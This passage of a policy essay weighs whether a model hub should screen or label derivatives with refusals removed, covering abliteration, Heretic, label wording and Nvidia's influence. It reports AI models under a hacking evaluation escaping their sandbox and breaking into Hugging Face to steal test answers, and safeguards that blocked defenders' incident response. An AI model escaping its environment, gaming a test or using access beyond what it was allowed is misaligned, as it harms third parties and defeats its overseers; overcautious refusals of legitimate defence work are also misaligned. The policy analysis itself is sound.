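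These users need a model that answers such questions, but it doesn't have to answer every question. A hub that tested only for dangerous help would have no reason to flag a model for giving frank medical advice or writing erotic fiction about adults. The hub would still have to check its test for mistakes, because a judge model may classify a fictional threat as real.

A rule against general loss of refusals would still burden hobbyists more than companies. Experts helped Perplexity choose which topics R1 1776 should answer. A hobbyist can use Heretic for free, but it suppresses refusals in general, not just unnecessary ones. Someone who wants a better writing assistant may end up with a model that also helps with phishing.

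Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost every restriction removed. Catherine Flick is more opposed to releasing models without safeguards, partly because the people who publish them can't control them afterwards. Publishers of ordinary open-weight models can't control them either, so her objection depends on how much protection the original refusals gave.

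### The July 2026 intrusion

Defenders of unrestricted models often cite an attack on Hugging Face. On 11 July 2026, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AI agents broke into the company's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software. Over a weekend they stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in, and the company shut the intruders out after two days.

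Hugging Face's security team then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released a month earlier, on the company's own computers. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days, without sending the stolen credentials or attack data to anyone else.

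Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems based on real software flaws. To measure their full abilities, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and left off the filters it uses in its public products.

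The test environment had no direct internet access. The models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to reach the production database where the answers were stored.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini (2026) quotes both men in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

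The intrusion is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help, and that a capable model on their own computers is valuable. But the team used the original release of GLM-5.2 from its developer, Z.ai, not an uncensored derivative. If a hub had removed every derivative that was less safe than its base, this model would still have been available. The case supports distributing open-weight models, but it doesn't show that defenders need versions with their refusals removed.

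One argument against a strict absolute limit on cyber ability is that, if a hub also applied it to base models, the hub could remove GLM-5.2, the model its own security team needed. The two-step test for cyber models would avoid this as long as GLM-5.2 still refused clearly malicious requests.

The attackers were models with reduced refusals, which supporters of screening could cite as evidence. But it is weak evidence about models downloaded from a hub, because OpenAI ran these models itself, gave them hacking problems to solve and used much more computing power than most people have.

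Defenders might also get help from commercial models through vetted access. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders. Such access helps only companies approved before an attack begins, and a small business may never apply. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

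In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng (2026) compares a language model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on how people use it than on how it was made. He would put more effort into responsible use and less into making models "safe". But a hammer's user has to supply the skill, so the comparison is less convincing for a model like GLM-5.3, which found and combined browser flaws with little help from its user.

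Ng still wants models to refuse requests for detailed instructions for harming oneself or others or committing clearly criminal acts. He argues for open models with fewer unnecessary refusals, so a hub could, without contradicting him, check whether derivatives still refuse those requests.

### Whose refusals become the standard

When a hub compares a derivative with its base model, it treats the base developer's choices as the norm. Some refusals reflect a government's demands, as with DeepSeek-R1, and others may only save the company from embarrassment. Such a comparison may therefore penalise users for disagreeing with choices they had no say in.

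If the hub instead chooses the prompts by likely harm, its own judgement becomes the standard, and Hugging Face has not always applied that judgement consistently.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that produced recordings of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder cited the licence condition against political use mentioned earlier, and said that Hugging Face's own terms banned impersonation without consent. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models doing essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice were still on the site.

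The ban on impersonation should have applied to models of both Xi and Biden. The name of one removed model referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, a mocking nickname for Xi, so the model may have been political satire, which many legal systems protect strongly. The timing also looked bad, because Hugging Face had confirmed only weeks earlier that China was blocking its site. But that doesn't prove the company was trying to please the Chinese government. Perhaps someone had complained about the Xi models and nobody about the Biden ones.

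A published test could make this kind of inconsistency less likely. If Hugging Face had checked every voice model of a politician against the same rule, it would have had to remove both sets or keep both. But a consistently applied rule could still be unfair, since a ban on imitating any politician would also remove a great deal of satire.

The objection is much weaker for malware or biological weapons than for subjects where people's politics affect what they consider harmful. A hub that removes models should therefore do so only for a short list of serious harms, even if its researchers test for more.

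### One hub and one owner

Hugging Face has 18 million users, so its rules affect far more people than a small website's do. A developer removed from it can move to GitHub, ModelScope or a torrent archive, but most users won't follow. For a developer who depends on Hugging Face to find an audience, removal can therefore matter almost as much as a legal ban. Yet nobody elected the people who write its rules, and they can change them without a public vote.

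Nvidia's planned purchase would add a conflict of interest. Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models on the hub, and it is in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, another developer of open models, according to Stan. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Hugging Face's founders once turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to protect the hub's independence.

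Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin models, told Forlini that Hugging Face was already a gatekeeper because it runs Transformers, a software library that new models depend on. He thinks Nvidia's ownership will give Hugging Face an incentive to favour Nvidia and disadvantage its competitors, even without any conspiracy. Hartford was talking about hardware, but screening could create the same problem. A hub might investigate derivatives of a rival's model more often, or choose tests that its owner's models do well on.

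Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favour looser rules, because it sells the chips that people use to run open models and gains when more people use those models. It may be more likely to tolerate a dangerous but popular model than to remove too many models. Either way, outsiders could check for favouritism if the hub published its tests and reported how often it flagged and restricted each developer's derivatives, including Nvidia's.

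Even if the hub declined to screen models, it would still decide which ones to show first in search results and which to run on its own computers. It could still remove models case by case, as it did with the GLM-5.3 derivative, without telling the public why. A written screening rule could limit that discretion if the hub applied the rule to its owner too.

### Objections to labels and scores

Some objections are much weaker when the hub only publishes information about a model.

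| Objection | Removing a model | Publishing a label or score |
|---|---|---|
| A government order violates free speech in the US | Serious if weights or outputs are speech | Weaker for plain facts, but serious for scores on lawful opinions |
| The response is disproportionate in Europe | Strong when a milder response would work | Weak if the information is accurate |
| Legitimate users need the model | Strong if they have no good alternative | Weak, because they can still download it |
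| The test imposes someone else's values | Strong on disputed subjects | Also applies, because someone has to choose what to measure |
| One company has too much power | Strong | Also applies, because a warning can drive users to a competitor |

A security researcher loses almost nothing when an uncensored model is accurately labelled, and the label may even make the model easier to find. But a label can have much the same effect as removal for users whose employers forbid models with warnings. If the hub also ranks labelled models lower in search, their uploaders lose part of their audience.

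The wording of a label also matters, because "unsafe" is a judgement, and so is "regression" to people who think the original model refused too much. A hub could instead report, for example, that a derivative answered 41 of 50 requests for malware while its base model answered 6, and include the figures for harmless requests. Readers could then decide whether the change was an improvement. Weidmann would have little reason to object to such a label, since it would confirm his own description of these models as answering machines.
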